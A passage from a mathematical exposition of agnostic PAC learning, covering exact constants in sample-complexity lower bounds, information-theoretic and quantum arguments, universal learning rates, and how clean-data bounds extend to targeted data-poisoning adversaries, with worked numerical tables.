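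The restriction on ε requires √(d/(320n)) ≤ 1/64, which means n/d ≥ 64²/320 = 12.8. Kontorovich and Pinelis include this condition in the theorem, but *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* and Sutherland state the bound without it. Some such condition is necessary because excess error cannot exceed 1, and for d = 1,000 and n = 3 the threshold √(d/(320n)) is 1.02.

The textbook's constant of 512 gives a lower threshold than Anthony and Bartlett's 320, but the bound holds with probability at least 1/8 instead of 1/64. The textbook's proof also gives a bound at probability 1/64. The mean excess error is at least ρ/4, so the excess error exceeds 15ρ/64 with probability at least 1/4 − 15/64 = 1/64. With ρ = √(d/(8n)), this threshold is about √(d/(146n)), which is higher than Anthony and Bartlett's √(d/(320n)).

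Kontorovich and Pinelis raise the probability to 0.238 at the threshold √(d/(320n)). They also raise the threshold at probability 1/64 to √(d/(41.3n)). If n/d is only assumed to be at least 3, the probability 0.238 becomes 0.227 and the constant 41.3 becomes 49.6. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, the bounds compare as follows.

| Bound | The excess error exceeds | With probability at least |
|---|---|---|
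| Textbook proof, corrected | 0.0044 | 1/8 |
| Textbook steps at the lower probability | 0.0083 | 1/64 |
| Anthony and Bartlett | 0.0056 | 1/64 |
| Kontorovich and Pinelis, same threshold | 0.0056 | 0.238 |
| Kontorovich and Pinelis, same probability | 0.0156 | 1/64 |

All five rows use only the mean of the excess error and its largest possible value. For d = 10 this still understates the risk considerably. At a margin of 0.075, majority vote is wrong about any given point with probability about 0.226, nearly independently of the others. It gets all ten right in only about 8 percent of samples, and a single mistake adds 0.0075 to its excess error, so the excess error exceeds 0.0056 with probability about 92 percent. No learner can do better on every pattern, because majority vote also minimizes the average probability of making at least one mistake.

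### The exact constant

For the expected excess error, Kontorovich and Pinelis replace the estimates with an exact calculation. They first show that the class of all 2^d labellings of d points is the easiest class of VC dimension d. Every other such class shatters some set of d points, where it produces the same labellings, and its remaining points can only allow harder distributions. So a lower bound for the easiest class holds for all the others.

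On this class they find a learner whose worst-case excess error is the smallest possible, for every n and d. At each point it predicts the majority label, and in a tie it predicts the label that appeared there first. At a point not in the sample, it flips a fair coin, because a fixed prediction such as 0 would make the patterns with a 1 there harder than the rest. With the flip, the learner's excess error depends on the weights and the margins but not on the signs, so it is the same for all 2^d patterns, and the proof loses nothing by replacing the worst pattern with the average.

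They also compute the average itself. Let e(k) be the error probability of majority vote after k flips, and let N be the random number of examples at one point, which is binomial with mean n/d. For equal weights and a common margin ρ, the smallest average over the sign patterns that any learner can achieve is exactly

ρ · E[e(N)].

Jensen's inequality can't be applied directly to e(k) to replace N by its mean, because e(k) isn't convex. At ρ = 0.2, the error probability is 0.4 after one flip, 0.4 after two and 0.352 after three. If a point received one example half the time and three the other half, the average error probability would be 0.376, less than the 0.4 for exactly two. Kontorovich and Pinelis therefore apply the inequality to a lower curve that joins the values of e(k) at k = 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on by straight lines. They prove that this is the highest convex curve that never rises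 above e(k).

As n/d grows, the worst-case excess error of the voting rule approaches

0.16997·√(d/n),

and no other choice of weights and margins gives a larger limit. The approach is fast. With equal weights and the best common margin, the constant is already 0.1676 for n = 5 and d = 2, and 0.1697 for n = 50 and d = 2. It can also lie above the limit: for n = 50 and d = 20 it is 0.1747. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, a closed-form bound in the same paper guarantees an excess error of at least 0.0169, while the limiting formula gives 0.0170.

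For d = 10, the three bounds on the expected excess error give the following values.

| Bound | Excess error at n = 1,000 | Sample size at which the bound falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook proof, 0.088·√(d/n) | 0.0088 | 781 |
| Overlap bound, 0.125·√(d/n) | 0.0125 | 1,563 |
| Exact limit, 0.170·√(d/n) | 0.0170 | about 2,890 |

On the easiest class, about 2,890 examples are also enough, since the voting rule then has a worst-case excess error of about 0.01. So no proof can raise that figure much for all classes of VC dimension 10 at once. The tie-breaking rule hardly matters at this sample size, because any learner that minimizes mistakes on the training sample agrees with the voting rule except at ties and unseen points, and the difference in worst-case excess error is at most of order d/n.

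A richer class of the same VC dimension may need more than 2,890 examples. Upper bounds of order √(d/n) limit how many more it could need, but Kontorovich and Pinelis think current methods can't determine the exact constant for the hardest class.

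## Why no adversary is needed, and what the bound leaves possible

The proof involves no tampering with the data, though it can seem to involve an adversary because it matches each learner with a distribution on which that learner does badly. A poisoning adversary replaces part of an honest sample. In the proof, the training examples and the test example are all drawn independently from the same fixed distribution, and the only choice is that distribution's signs, weights and margin.

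The signs can be chosen at random. Suppose the margin is near 0.075 and a separate toss of a fair coin decides which diagnosis is likelier for each of the ten images. At n = 1,000, every learner has an average excess error of at least 0.0169. For the voting rule of Kontorovich and Pinelis, all 1,024 sign patterns give the same excess error, so an opponent who knew the rule could not increase the error by choosing the pattern. Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, place this step from a random target to a worst one at the heart of "essentially all minimax lower bounds we are aware of".

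The equal weights are hardly contrived, but the objection has some force for the margin, because the proof matches it to the sample size. If each image instead gets a random margin, uniform between 0 and 0.2, the best learner's average excess error at n = 1,000 is 0.0115 by the normal approximation, about two thirds of the worst-case 0.017. At n = 100,000 it is 0.00013, compared with 0.0017 for the worst margin at that sample size. So a source chosen without regard to the learner can produce most of the worst-case excess error at one sample size, but its share falls as the data grow.

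### Too little evidence about each label

Arunachalam and de Wolf prove the lower bound by counting information, as Fano's method does. Getting most of the d signs right takes a number of bits proportional to d, and a sample of n examples contains at most n times as much information about the signs as one example. A small sample can therefore contain too little information to get most of the signs right, even if no adversary has corrupted it.

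Let ent(p) be the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At a margin of 0.075, one label gives 1 − ent(0.5375), or roughly 0.0041 bits, of information about the sign at its image. A thousand labels give at most 4.1 of the ten bits in the signs of the ten images. If a learner is wrong on a fraction e of the images on average, its predictions contain at least 10·(1 − ent(e)) bits about the signs. This can't exceed 4.1, so e is at least 14 percent and the excess error is at least 0.0108.

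That figure is lower than 0.0169, but the argument doesn't depend on majority votes or any other particular rule. It also shows that the bound requires labels to be both noisy and too few. Each image would need only one example if the labels had no noise, and the noise would average out over unlimited examples.

### What doesn't help the learner

Processing a sample can't add information about the signs, so the count of 4.1 bits covers everything a learner might do with its data.

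Randomization is the simplest case, because the learner's coin tosses are independent of the signs. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) takes its coin lemma from Anthony and Bartlett, and the lemma allows randomized guesses for this reason.

Hypotheses outside the class H don't help because H already contains the best possible function for every sign pattern. They can help in the realizable setting. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) recounts that some classes force every learner that stays inside H to an error of order d·ln(n/d)/n, while learners that may leave H achieve an error of order d/n. At d = 10 and n = 1,000, the logarithmic factor is about 4.6.

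More computation doesn't help either, because the theorem allows a learner to be any function from samples to hypotheses, however long it takes to run. On the hard distributions, the best such function only counts labels at ten points. Arunachalam and de Wolf cite a result of Servedio and Gortler about a class that a quantum computer can learn in polynomial time from ordinary examples. A classical computer can do this only if it can also factor a family of integers that most researchers believe are hard to factor. The quantum computer learns this class faster, but it doesn't need fewer examples.

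A learner might also know exactly how often each unlabelled point occurs, for instance from a huge archive of undiagnosed scans. All the hard distributions put weight 1/d on the same d points, so the learner can infer nothing about the signs from these frequencies. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, make the same observation about the realizable lower bound.

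On other distributions, knowing the distribution can greatly reduce the number of labelled examples a learner needs. In one example from Golovnev and colleagues, each x is a string of N bits and each hypothesis outputs one of the bits, which gives a VC dimension of about log₂ N. One bit is a fair coin, and every other bit is 1 only one time in a hundred. Any two of those other bits disagree less than 2 percent of the time, so a learner that knows which bit is fair only has to decide whether the target is that bit or one of the rest. The number of examples it needs doesn't grow with N. Golovnev and colleagues prove that a learner without this knowledge needs, on some distributions, on the order of log N times as many labelled examples.

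One resource on the list is the quantum example, a superposition of all labelled examples in which each one's amplitude is the square root of its probability. Measuring it yields an ordinary example, so a quantum learner can always do at least as well as a classical one. For some known distributions it does far better. If the target is a linear function of N bits (the parity of some subset of the bits) and all inputs are equally likely, a classical learner needs about N examples, while a quantum learner can identify the function from one quantum example with probability 1/2.

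That advantage disappears when the learner has to cope with every distribution. For a single coin, the overlap between the quantum states of the positive and the negative coin is √(1−ρ²) per example. Helstrom's formula for the best measurement then gives an error probability of exactly

½(1 − √(1 − (1−ρ²)^n)),

which is the overlap bound from the single-coin argument. At n = 100 and ρ = 0.075, quantum examples lower the chance of a wrong guess from 22.7 to 17.2 percent. When the error probability is small, they roughly halve the number of examples needed.

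For d points, the information count falls short by a logarithmic factor, because Arunachalam and de Wolf can only show that a quantum example carries at most on the order of ε²·log(d/ε) bits. They remove the logarithm with a second proof. In it, they restrict the sign patterns to codewords of an error-correcting code, so that approximating a pattern is enough to identify it, and then compute the success probability of one particular measurement. The resulting bound is again d/ε², up to a constant factor.

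### Fixed labels that behave like noise

Labels can be noisy in the relevant sense without being random. Ben-David and colleagues study sources in which every x has one fixed label, but H may contain no hypothesis that reproduces all of them. To adapt the ten-image example, replace each image with a group of a million different scans that every hypothesis labels alike, and let 53.75 percent of each group have the same diagnosis. A sample of 1,000 rarely contains the same scan twice, so its labels look just like coin flips. Memorizing the sampled scans helps the learner little, because they make up only 0.01 percent of the ten million. In 2014 Ben-David and Urner proved that for every d there is a class of VC dimension d that still needs order d/ε² examples when labels are fixed.

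Whether memorizing helps depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of points on which two hypotheses disagree. When K is finite, Ben-David and colleagues prove that order

K^(1/3) · d^(2/3) / ε

examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors and terms for the confidence level, and that some classes need that many. With single images K = d = 10, and the expression is 10/ε, the realizable rate. With ten groups of a million scans K is ten million, and it is 1,000/ε. At ε = 0.01 the first comes to 1,000 examples and the second to 100,000, which is also the value of d/ε². So for a class of small diameter, fixed labels remove most of the cost of the agnostic setting. Halfspaces have infinite diameter, and for such classes Ben-David and Urner's lower bound of order log(1/δ)/ε² applies.

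### The matching upper bound

The √(d/n) rate in the lower bound can't be raised, because empirical risk minimization attains it. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all hypotheses in H, between training error and true error. The best hypothesis in H has true error L*, so its training error is at most L* + Δ. Empirical risk minimization picks the hypothesis with the lowest training error, which is therefore also at most L* + Δ. The true error of that hypothesis is at most Δ higher, or L* + 2Δ. By Talagrand's bound, Δ is at most of order √(d/n).

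Empirical risk minimization is optimal in the agnostic setting but not in the realizable one, even though the agnostic setting is harder. *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* (Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas, 2025) explains that a worst-case guarantee over all distributions measures a learner only on the hardest of them. Empirical risk minimization can waste data on easy distributions, and the waste doesn't appear in the guarantee as long as it stays below √(d/n).

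The same rate also holds for partial concept classes, in which a hypothesis may be undefined at some points, although the argument through Δ does not work there. Empirical risk minimization can fail on such classes, but *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives another learner that needs only order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, which matches the known lower bound.

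### How the rate depends on the best error

The hard coins have a best error close to one half, so √(d/n) is pessimistic for a problem on which some hypothesis in H is nearly perfect. If the best error L* enters the bound, the optimal excess error at confidence 1−δ is, up to a constant factor,

√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

The first term dominates when L* exceeds (d + log(1/δ))/n, and below that the problem is practically realizable. The following values are for d = 10 and omit the constants and the log(1/δ) terms.

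| Best error L* | Rate at n = 1,000 | Rate at n = 100,000 | n at which the rate is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.0011 | about 2,600 |
| 0.3 | 0.065 | 0.0056 | about 32,000 |

A best error of 1 percent doubles the rate at n = 1,000 and raises it elevenfold at n = 100,000. With enough data, even a little noise or a small mismatch between the class and the data dominates the rate.

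The lower bound behind this formula goes back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), and the upper bound took thirty years to catch up. Hanneke and colleagues showed that empirical risk minimization falls short of it. So does every other proper learner, meaning one that always outputs a member of H. For each d, and for L* between a multiple of d·ln(n/d)/n and a small constant, they construct a class on which every proper learner has, with probability at least 1/16 on some distribution, an excess error of order

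√(L*·d·ln(1/L*)/n).

The construction has about d/L* points, all labeled 1. Every hypothesis in H mislabels exactly d of them, so a proper learner can only choose which d to get wrong, and it should choose those that occur least often. But with so many points, some look rarer in the sample than they are, so the learner can easily choose badly. An improper learner can predict 1 everywhere and make no errors. The extra factor √(ln(1/L*)) is modest, about 2.1 at L* = 0.01 and 1.1 at L* = 0.3.

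Their improper learner avoids this factor by using disagreement between hypotheses. If all the nearly optimal hypotheses agree almost everywhere, empirical risk minimization already attains the better rate. If two of them disagree on many points, exactly one is wrong at each of those points, so both must be right more often where they agree. The learner sets the region of disagreement aside, repeats the step on the easier remainder, and trains a separate hypothesis for the points it set aside. Its guarantee has the right first term but multiplies the second by ln⁵(n/d), which is about 2,070 at n/d = 100.

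Asilis and colleagues removed the logarithms, but their guarantee is 2.1 times the best error, L*, plus terms of the optimal order. This guarantee is optimal when L* is at most of order d/n. At L* = 0.3, it allows an error of 0.63, which is worse than random guessing.

The learner of Mathiasen and colleagues, from August 2026, has neither defect. It starts from a rule that predicts one hidden label from the other n−1 labelled examples. The 2^n possible labellings of the n points form the corners of a cube, and hiding one label leaves two candidates, which are the ends of an edge. A rule therefore amounts to picking one end of every edge. If each label is hidden in turn, the number of mistakes equals the number of edges at the true corner on which the rule picked the other end. Mathiasen and colleagues show how to pick the ends so that this number exceeds the number of mistakes of the best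 hypothesis, m, by at most

120·√(dm) + 7,202·d.

The learner averages the rule's predictions over training sets of increasing size and uses fresh examples to convert the average into a definite label.

Each stage increases the constant. The final guarantee is the optimal formula multiplied by 2·10⁸, with log(48/δ) in place of log(1/δ), or by 7·10⁸ in the simpler form with log(1/δ). For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is above 1, and so gives no information, until n reaches about 3.4 billion, even at L* = 0. The theorem establishes how the optimal error scales, but its constant is too large to be useful for planning a data set. The best constant is known for the ten-image family, where it is 0.17.

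### Learning curves for a fixed distribution

The hard margin shrinks as n grows, so the bound √(d/n) doesn't describe how a learner improves on any one problem. If the ten images stay at a margin of 0.075, the voting rule's excess error at n = 1,000 is 0.017, as large as the worst case. At n = 10,000 it is 0.0007, while the worst margin for that sample size gives 0.0054. At n = 100,000 it is below 10⁻¹³. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) describes the worst-case rate as the upper envelope of such learning curves, where each curve touches or approaches the envelope at some n and then falls below it.

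For finite classes the drop is always exponential, and Hanneke and Moran give a short proof. Let γ be the gap between the best error in H and the next larger one. Empirical risk minimization can pick a hypothesis that isn't among the best only if the training error of some hypothesis is off by at least γ/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most

2·|H|·exp(−nγ²/2),

where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The speed depends on γ, which the learner doesn't know and which can be arbitrarily small. For the ten images γ is 0.0075, and the expression falls below 1 only when n passes about 271,000, long after the actual excess error has become negligible.

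Hanneke and Moran then sort all hypothesis classes by the best rate that one learner can achieve on every fixed distribution, where the constants may depend on the distribution. The classification depends on two kinds of trees. A Littlestone tree has one point at each node and a branch for each of that point's two possible labels. A VCL tree has one point at the root, two at each node of the next level, then three, and so on, with a branch for every labelling of a node's points. A class shatters either kind of tree if every finite path of labels agrees with some hypothesis in the class.

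| Class | Agnostic rate | Realizable rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least two hypotheses | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | All labellings of ten points |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−o(n)) | e^(−n) | Thresholds on the whole numbers |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | o(1/√n) | 1/n | Thresholds on the real line |
| Infinite VCL tree | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | All labellings of an infinite set |

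A rate of e^(−o(n)) is slightly slower than exponential, and a rate of o(1/√n) is faster than 1/√n by a factor that grows without limit. On the real line, another point always lies between the thresholds that are still possible, so the tree never ends. On the whole numbers, if a rule labels every number from some cutoff upwards with 1, a single point labelled 1 leaves only finitely many possible cutoffs.

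A class of finite VC dimension can't shatter an infinite VCL tree, so on unpoisoned data a suitable learner's excess error falls faster than 1/√n on every fixed distribution. No learner can guarantee a faster rate uniformly over all distributions. The VC dimension doesn't determine the rates on fixed distributions. For example, the non-decreasing 0–1 functions on pairs of whole numbers have infinite VC dimension, so no worst-case guarantee exists for them, but their excess error still falls almost exponentially on each fixed distribution.

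No rate sharper than o(1/√n) holds for the classes in that row. A distribution can contain infinitely many uncertain points with weights p₁, p₂, … and margins ρ₁, ρ₂, …. Point i is hardest at sample sizes near 1/(p_i·ρ_i²), where it adds order √(p_i/n) to the excess error. The weights sum to at most 1, so they tend to zero, and the additions become small compared with 1/√n. But shrinking ρ_i can make the hardest sample size for point i arbitrarily large, so the advantage over 1/√n can grow arbitrarily slowly.

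These results concern the best possible learners, and simpler learners can have slower rates. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) reports that, in the realizable setting, empirical risk minimization has four possible rates on the classes it can learn: e^(−n), 1/n, log(n)/n and arbitrarily slow. The log(n)/n rate doesn't occur for optimal learners.

In the realizable setting, a single distribution can also force an error close to the worst-case rate at infinitely many sample sizes n. Antos and Lugosi prove this for a class with k separate unit intervals, each with its own threshold, and uniformly distributed points. For every learner, some fixed choice of thresholds makes the expected error exceed (1−c)·k/(2n) at infinitely many n, however small the constant c > 0. The VC dimension is k, and the best general upper bound is k/n, so at those n the error is within about a factor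 of two of the worst case. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, k/(2n) is 0.005 and k/n is 0.01.

The ten images can't behave like this because, with enough data, the learner can work out how to label every one. With a threshold on an interval, however many examples the learner sees, there is still a gap between the last point labelled 1 and the first labelled 0, and the learner doesn't know where in that gap the threshold lies. Antos and Lugosi extend the result to halfspaces, balls and certain neural networks, with the number of parameters replacing k.

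Their proof needs more than an average over random targets. Suppose each hypothesis assigns the label 1 to a single whole number and 0 to all others, and both the examples and the target come from a distribution with a long tail. The error, averaged over targets, then falls no faster than about n^(−5/2). Yet if a learner predicts 1 only at a number it has already seen with the label 1, its error falls exponentially for every fixed target. The average at each n comes mostly from rare targets that the sample has missed, and these targets change with n. Antos and Lugosi therefore rule this out by requiring that, along some sequence of sample sizes, the largest error over the targets stay within a constant factor of the average.

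## Poisoned data and the small-sample reduction

For a class of finite VC dimension d, a suitable learner's excess error on honest data falls to zero on every fixed distribution as the sample size n grows. It may not fall to zero if an adversary can replace a fixed share η of the sample, because the number of false examples then grows with n. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the optimal worst-case excess error against such an adversary is of order √(dη) for large n, up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound covers every sample size, but their proof gives an attack only for large samples. For small samples, it relies on the lower bound of order √(d/n) for honest data.

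### The targeted poisoning game

A loan applicant who can alter part of a bank's training data only needs to get one application approved, not to ruin the bank's model. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) use this example in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* to motivate a model of poisoning in which the adversary knows the test example before tampering with the data. Chornomaz and colleagues describe this model of poisoning as a game in five steps.

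1. The adversary chooses a distribution D over labelled examples.
2. Chance draws a training sample S of n examples from D and, independently, a test example (x, y).
3. The adversary sees S and (x, y), including the correct label y, and replaces at most ηn of the training examples. The result is the poisoned sample S′.
4. The learner receives S′ and outputs a hypothesis. It doesn't know which examples are false or which x comes next.
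5. The learner succeeds if its hypothesis predicts y at x.

Step 1 gives the adversary no more power than the clean bound already allows, since that bound also takes the worst distribution for each learner. The new power comes in step 3, where the adversary may replace a training example with any point and any label. It can't change the sample size or the test example.

The learner may toss coins in step 4. In the basic version of the game, the adversary knows the learner's procedure but not the outcomes of the tosses. In a stricter version, it sees the outcomes too. Chornomaz and colleagues show how to convert any learner into one that does at least as well in the stricter version as the original did in the basic one.

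Knowing the test example lets the adversary concentrate its budget. In the running example of ten equally frequent images, suppose the adversary may replace one training example. An untargeted adversary must choose which image to attack without knowing whether the test patient will have it. A targeted adversary sees the test image first and then changes the label of a training example with that image, so a budget of one puts all ten images at risk.

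### The error under attack

The set of samples within budget, written B_η(S), contains every sample of n examples that differs from S in at most ηn places. With n = 1,000 and η = 0.001, the adversary may change one example. If the adversary uses only the ten images and two labels, there are 20 possible examples, so each of the 1,000 places has 19 alternatives. B_η(S) then has 19,001 members, including S itself.

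The poisoned error of a learner A averages the worst case within this set:

L_η(A) = E[ sup over S′ in B_η(S) of P(A(S′)(x) ≠ y) ].

The expectation is over the honest sample and the test example, and the probability is over the learner's coin tosses. The supremum is inside the expectation, so each pair of sample and test example has its own worst S′. The poisoned error is therefore the share of test examples on which the adversary could make the learner fail if it could choose a new S′ for each one. It need not be the error of any single hypothesis.

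The poisoned excess error is

L_η(A) − L*,

where L* is still the best error in H on clean data. A fixed hypothesis doesn't depend on the training sample, so no replacement can change its error, and the best hypothesis in H has error L* with or without the attack. Any damage from poisoning therefore shows up in full in the excess error.

Other results use a more lenient comparison. For the agnostic setting, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues construct a deterministic learner whose error under poisoning is at most a constant multiple of L*, plus a term of order dη. On the ten images with margin 0.075, L* is 0.4625. If the constant were 2, the guarantee would allow an error above 0.925, which is too loose to distinguish an excess of 0.017 over L* from no excess. The small-sample reduction therefore needs a comparison with L* itself.

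### The clean bound as a bound for poisoned data

The reduction starts from the fact that the adversary may leave the sample alone. Since S belongs to B_η(S), the supremum is at least the learner's chance of error on S. Averaging over samples and test examples shows that the poisoned error is never below the clean error, for any learner and any distribution. Hanneke and colleagues state this inequality for deterministic learners, and Chornomaz and colleagues extend it to randomized ones. Subtracting L* from both sides gives

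poisoned excess error ≥ clean excess error.

The same reasoning shows that a larger budget never helps the learner, because a larger η only adds samples to B_η(S).

The clean bound gives a distribution on which the right-hand side is of order √(d/n). Chornomaz and colleagues take the bound from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). The constant in the heading of the textbook's section on the bound is wrong, but this doesn't affect the reduction, which uses only the bound's order.

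What remains is to compare √(d/n) with √(dη). Suppose dη < 1 and

n ≤ (6/η)·ln(64/√(dη)).

Dividing d by both sides gives d/n ≥ dη/(6·ln(64/√(dη))), and therefore

√(d/n) ≥ √(dη) / √(6·ln(64/√(dη))).

This matches the theorem's bound of order √(dη) for poisoned data, up to the logarithmic factor in the denominator, even though the adversary has not replaced any examples.

For a budget of 1/d or more, √(dη) is at least 1, and the theorem reduces to the claim that the excess error is at least some constant. Chornomaz and colleagues call this case clear. It can be proved by lowering the budget to just under 1/d, which can only help the learner. The sample-size threshold is then about 25d. Up to that size, the clean bound with the constant 0.125 gives an excess error of at least 0.025, and beyond it the large-sample bound gives about 1/36, or 0.028.

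The distribution in the theorem can depend on the learner and n, so the proof can use different hard distributions for small and large samples.

### Before and after the first replacement

If n is below 1/η, then ηn is less than one, and the adversary can't replace even one example. B_η(S) then contains only S, so poisoned and clean error are equal for every learner and every distribution, and the reduction loses nothing.

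When n < 1/η, √(dη) is too low an estimate of the excess error. With d = 10 and η = 10⁻⁶, for instance, √(dη) is 0.0032, while the clean bound at n = 1,000 is 0.017. The upper bound of Chornomaz and colleagues, which guarantees an excess error of order √(dη) up to a logarithmic factor, therefore assumes n ≥ 1/η. Without that condition, it would guarantee, for small enough η, a lower excess error than any learner can achieve even on clean data. The lower bound doesn't need this condition.

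From n = 1/η up to the threshold, the adversary can replace some examples, but the proof still doesn't use these replacements. At d = 10 and η = 0.001, this range runs from 1,000 to about 38,800 examples. The budget is a whole number of examples, so at n = 1,999 the adversary can still replace only one, or 0.05 percent of the sample.

The following table compares the clean bound, using Kontorovich and Pinelis's constant of 0.17, with the bound from the large-sample proof. A dash means the large-sample bound is negative.

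| n | Replaceable examples | Clean bound | Large-sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.054 | – |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.017 | – |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0054 | – |
| 30,000 | 30 | 0.0031 | – |
| 38,800 | 38 | 0.0027 | 0.0029 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.0017 | 0.0044 |

For these values, the lower bound barely drops at the threshold, where the proof changes from one argument to the other. Chornomaz and colleagues round the large-sample bound down to √(dη)/36, which is 0.0028 here, and the clean bound is 0.0027.

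In some copies of their Theorem 4, the logarithm in the threshold contains √(dn) where the proof has √(dη). With √(dn), the condition would hold from about n = 363 in this example, but at that sample size the adversary can't yet replace anything and the large-sample proof gives no bound.

### Why the large-sample proof starts late

The large-sample proof first considers an oblivious adversary, which may replace D with any distribution within total variation distance η but must do so before the sample is drawn. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) compares this adversary with an adaptive one, which sees the sample and then edits up to ηn examples. In the version of Chornomaz and colleagues, the oblivious adversary does know the test example.

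Shifts of the distribution are easier to analyse than edits to the sample, because the learner still sees independent examples from a single distribution. Chornomaz and colleagues show that an oblivious adversary with budget η can force an excess error of √(dη)/16 at every sample size. To get a bound for the original game, they must show that an adversary who edits the sample can imitate the shift.

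A shift of size η can be made one example at a time, by pairing each honest example with a shifted one that differs from it with probability at most η. The number of differences in a sample of n examples is then at most binomial with mean ηn. But the editing adversary can replace at most ηn examples, and a binomial count with mean ηn often exceeds that limit. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore shift by only η/2, so that the average number of differences is at most ηn/2. By a Chernoff bound, the number then exceeds ηn with probability at most exp(−ηn/6).

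In those cases the editing adversary can't produce the shifted sample. The learner's mistakes might be concentrated on exactly such samples, so the proof subtracts their whole probability:

poisoned excess error ≥ √(dη)/(16√2) − exp(−ηn/6).

The √2 comes from halving the shift. At d = 10 and η = 0.001, the first term is 0.0044. The second term, the exponential, is 0.85 at n = 1,000 and still 0.19 at n = 10,000, and it falls below the first only at about n = 32,500. At the threshold, the exponential equals √(dη)/64. Subtracting this from the first term, √(dη)/(16√2), leaves about √(dη)/35, which gives the bound √(dη)/36.

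The first replacement becomes possible at n = 1/η, where the clean bound is 0.17·√(dη), with no logarithm. The logarithm appears because the exponential term must also fall below a fraction of √(dη), which requires a sample larger by a factor of order ln(1/(dη)). Since the clean bound falls as 1/√n, it is smaller at that threshold by a factor of order √(ln(1/(dη))).

The loss is small in practice. With the constant 0.17, the clean bound stays above √(dη)/36 until n reaches 37.4/η, for any d. The threshold exceeds 37.4/η only if dη is below about 0.016. At dη = 10⁻⁶, the clean bound at the threshold is three quarters of √(dη)/36, and it falls to half only if dη is below about 10⁻¹⁸. The constant matters more than the logarithm. Replacing 0.17 with the textbook's 0.088 lowers the clean bound at the threshold in the running example from 0.0027 to 0.0014.

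The threshold is also partly due to the Chernoff bound, which is loose for small counts. At n = 1,000 the number of differences averages 0.5 and exceeds one with probability 0.09, while the Chernoff bound gives 0.85. The exact probability is still twenty times the first term. But with exact binomial probabilities, the proof gives √(dη)/36 from about n = 23,000 on, where the clean bound is still 0.0035.

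With a smaller shift, the proof would work at even smaller sample sizes. If the adversary shifts by 0.000025 instead of 0.0005, two or more differences occur at n = 1,000 with probability 0.0003, and the forced excess error is 0.0010. The resulting bound of 0.0007 is positive as soon as the adversary has one replacement, but the clean bound at that sample size is 25 times higher, so using the attack there doesn't improve the result.

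Blanc and Valiant prove something much harder than the fact that edits can imitate shifts. They show that an algorithm that works against an oblivious adversary also works against the corresponding adaptive adversary if it is run on a random subsample of a larger sample. In their general theorem, the size of the larger sample grows as the fourth power of the original size. The lower bound here needs only the easier direction, which loses an exponentially small term but doesn't require a larger sample.

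In the realizable setting, Hanneke and colleagues prove that the adversary can force an error of order dη, with no logarithmic factor, at every n ≥ 1/η. For d ≥ 2, their distribution gives each of d−1 shattered points a weight of η/2 and puts the rest of the weight on one other point. Each of the d−1 points then occurs ηn/2 times on average. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1/2 it occurs at most ηn times, so the adversary can relabel every copy of it.

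The learner then has no reliable evidence about the label of that point. Multiplying the probabilities gives an error of at least η(d−1)/16. The proof treats the error as zero on samples where the rare point occurs too often, which weakens the bound by a factor of two. In the agnostic proof, unfavourable samples instead require a subtraction from a quantity that is already small, and if they had probability one half, the subtraction would eliminate it.

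### Whether the adversary does any harm

When an adversary has budget η, no learner can guarantee an excess error below the level given in the theorem, whether the adversary or the shortage of data is responsible. The theorem is therefore still correct where the bound would hold without poisoning. Someone deciding how far to trust a prediction cares about the total error. The reduction is also necessary for the theorem to hold at every n, because no attack exists when n < 1/η.

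The objection is right insofar as the bound shouldn't be read as a measure of damage. For a given learner and distribution, the damage is the poisoned error minus the clean error, and the reduction shows only that this difference isn't negative. The difference can be zero. For example, if the likelier label is 1 on all ten images, with margin 0.075, a learner that ignores its data and always predicts 0 has an excess error of 0.075 whether or not the data is poisoned.

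Both papers on targeted poisoning use a separate quantity for this, the learner's prediction stability. In the version for randomized learners, the adversary chooses the sample within budget that makes the prediction at the test point most likely to differ from the prediction on the honest sample. Prediction stability is the probability that they differ, averaged over honest samples and test points. The damage can't exceed this average, because poisoning can add a mistake only by changing a prediction. It is zero for the learner that always predicts 0, since that learner's prediction never changes.

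For other learners, the damage can be large even in the range where the proof leaves it out. Suppose a learner takes a separate majority vote at each image and settles ties with a fair coin. With d = 10, n = 1,000 and a margin of 0.075 at every image, its excess error on clean data is 0.017. At η = 0.001, the adversary may relabel one example of the test image, which changes the lead in the vote by two. It can therefore force a mistake whenever the correct label of the test example is tied or one vote ahead. It can also turn a two-vote lead into a tie, which the coin settles correctly half the time.

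About 100 examples show the test image, and the lead has a standard deviation of about 10, so close votes are common. By the normal approximation, one false example in a thousand raises the voting rule's excess error from 0.017 to about 0.077, a factor of about four and a half. The reduction gives a lower bound of 0.017 with or without that example. This calculation covers only the voting rule, and a learner that randomizes more may lose less.

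An attack also gives a lower bound on the worst-case poisoned error of every learner in this range. The realizable construction of Hanneke and colleagues is also valid in the agnostic setting, with L* = 0. For d = 10 and η = 0.001, it forces a poisoned excess error of at least 0.00056 for every n ≥ 1,000. At n = 10,000, each rare point occurs five times on average, and a learner that memorizes labels and guesses at unseen points would have an error of only about 0.000015 on unpoisoned data from this distribution.

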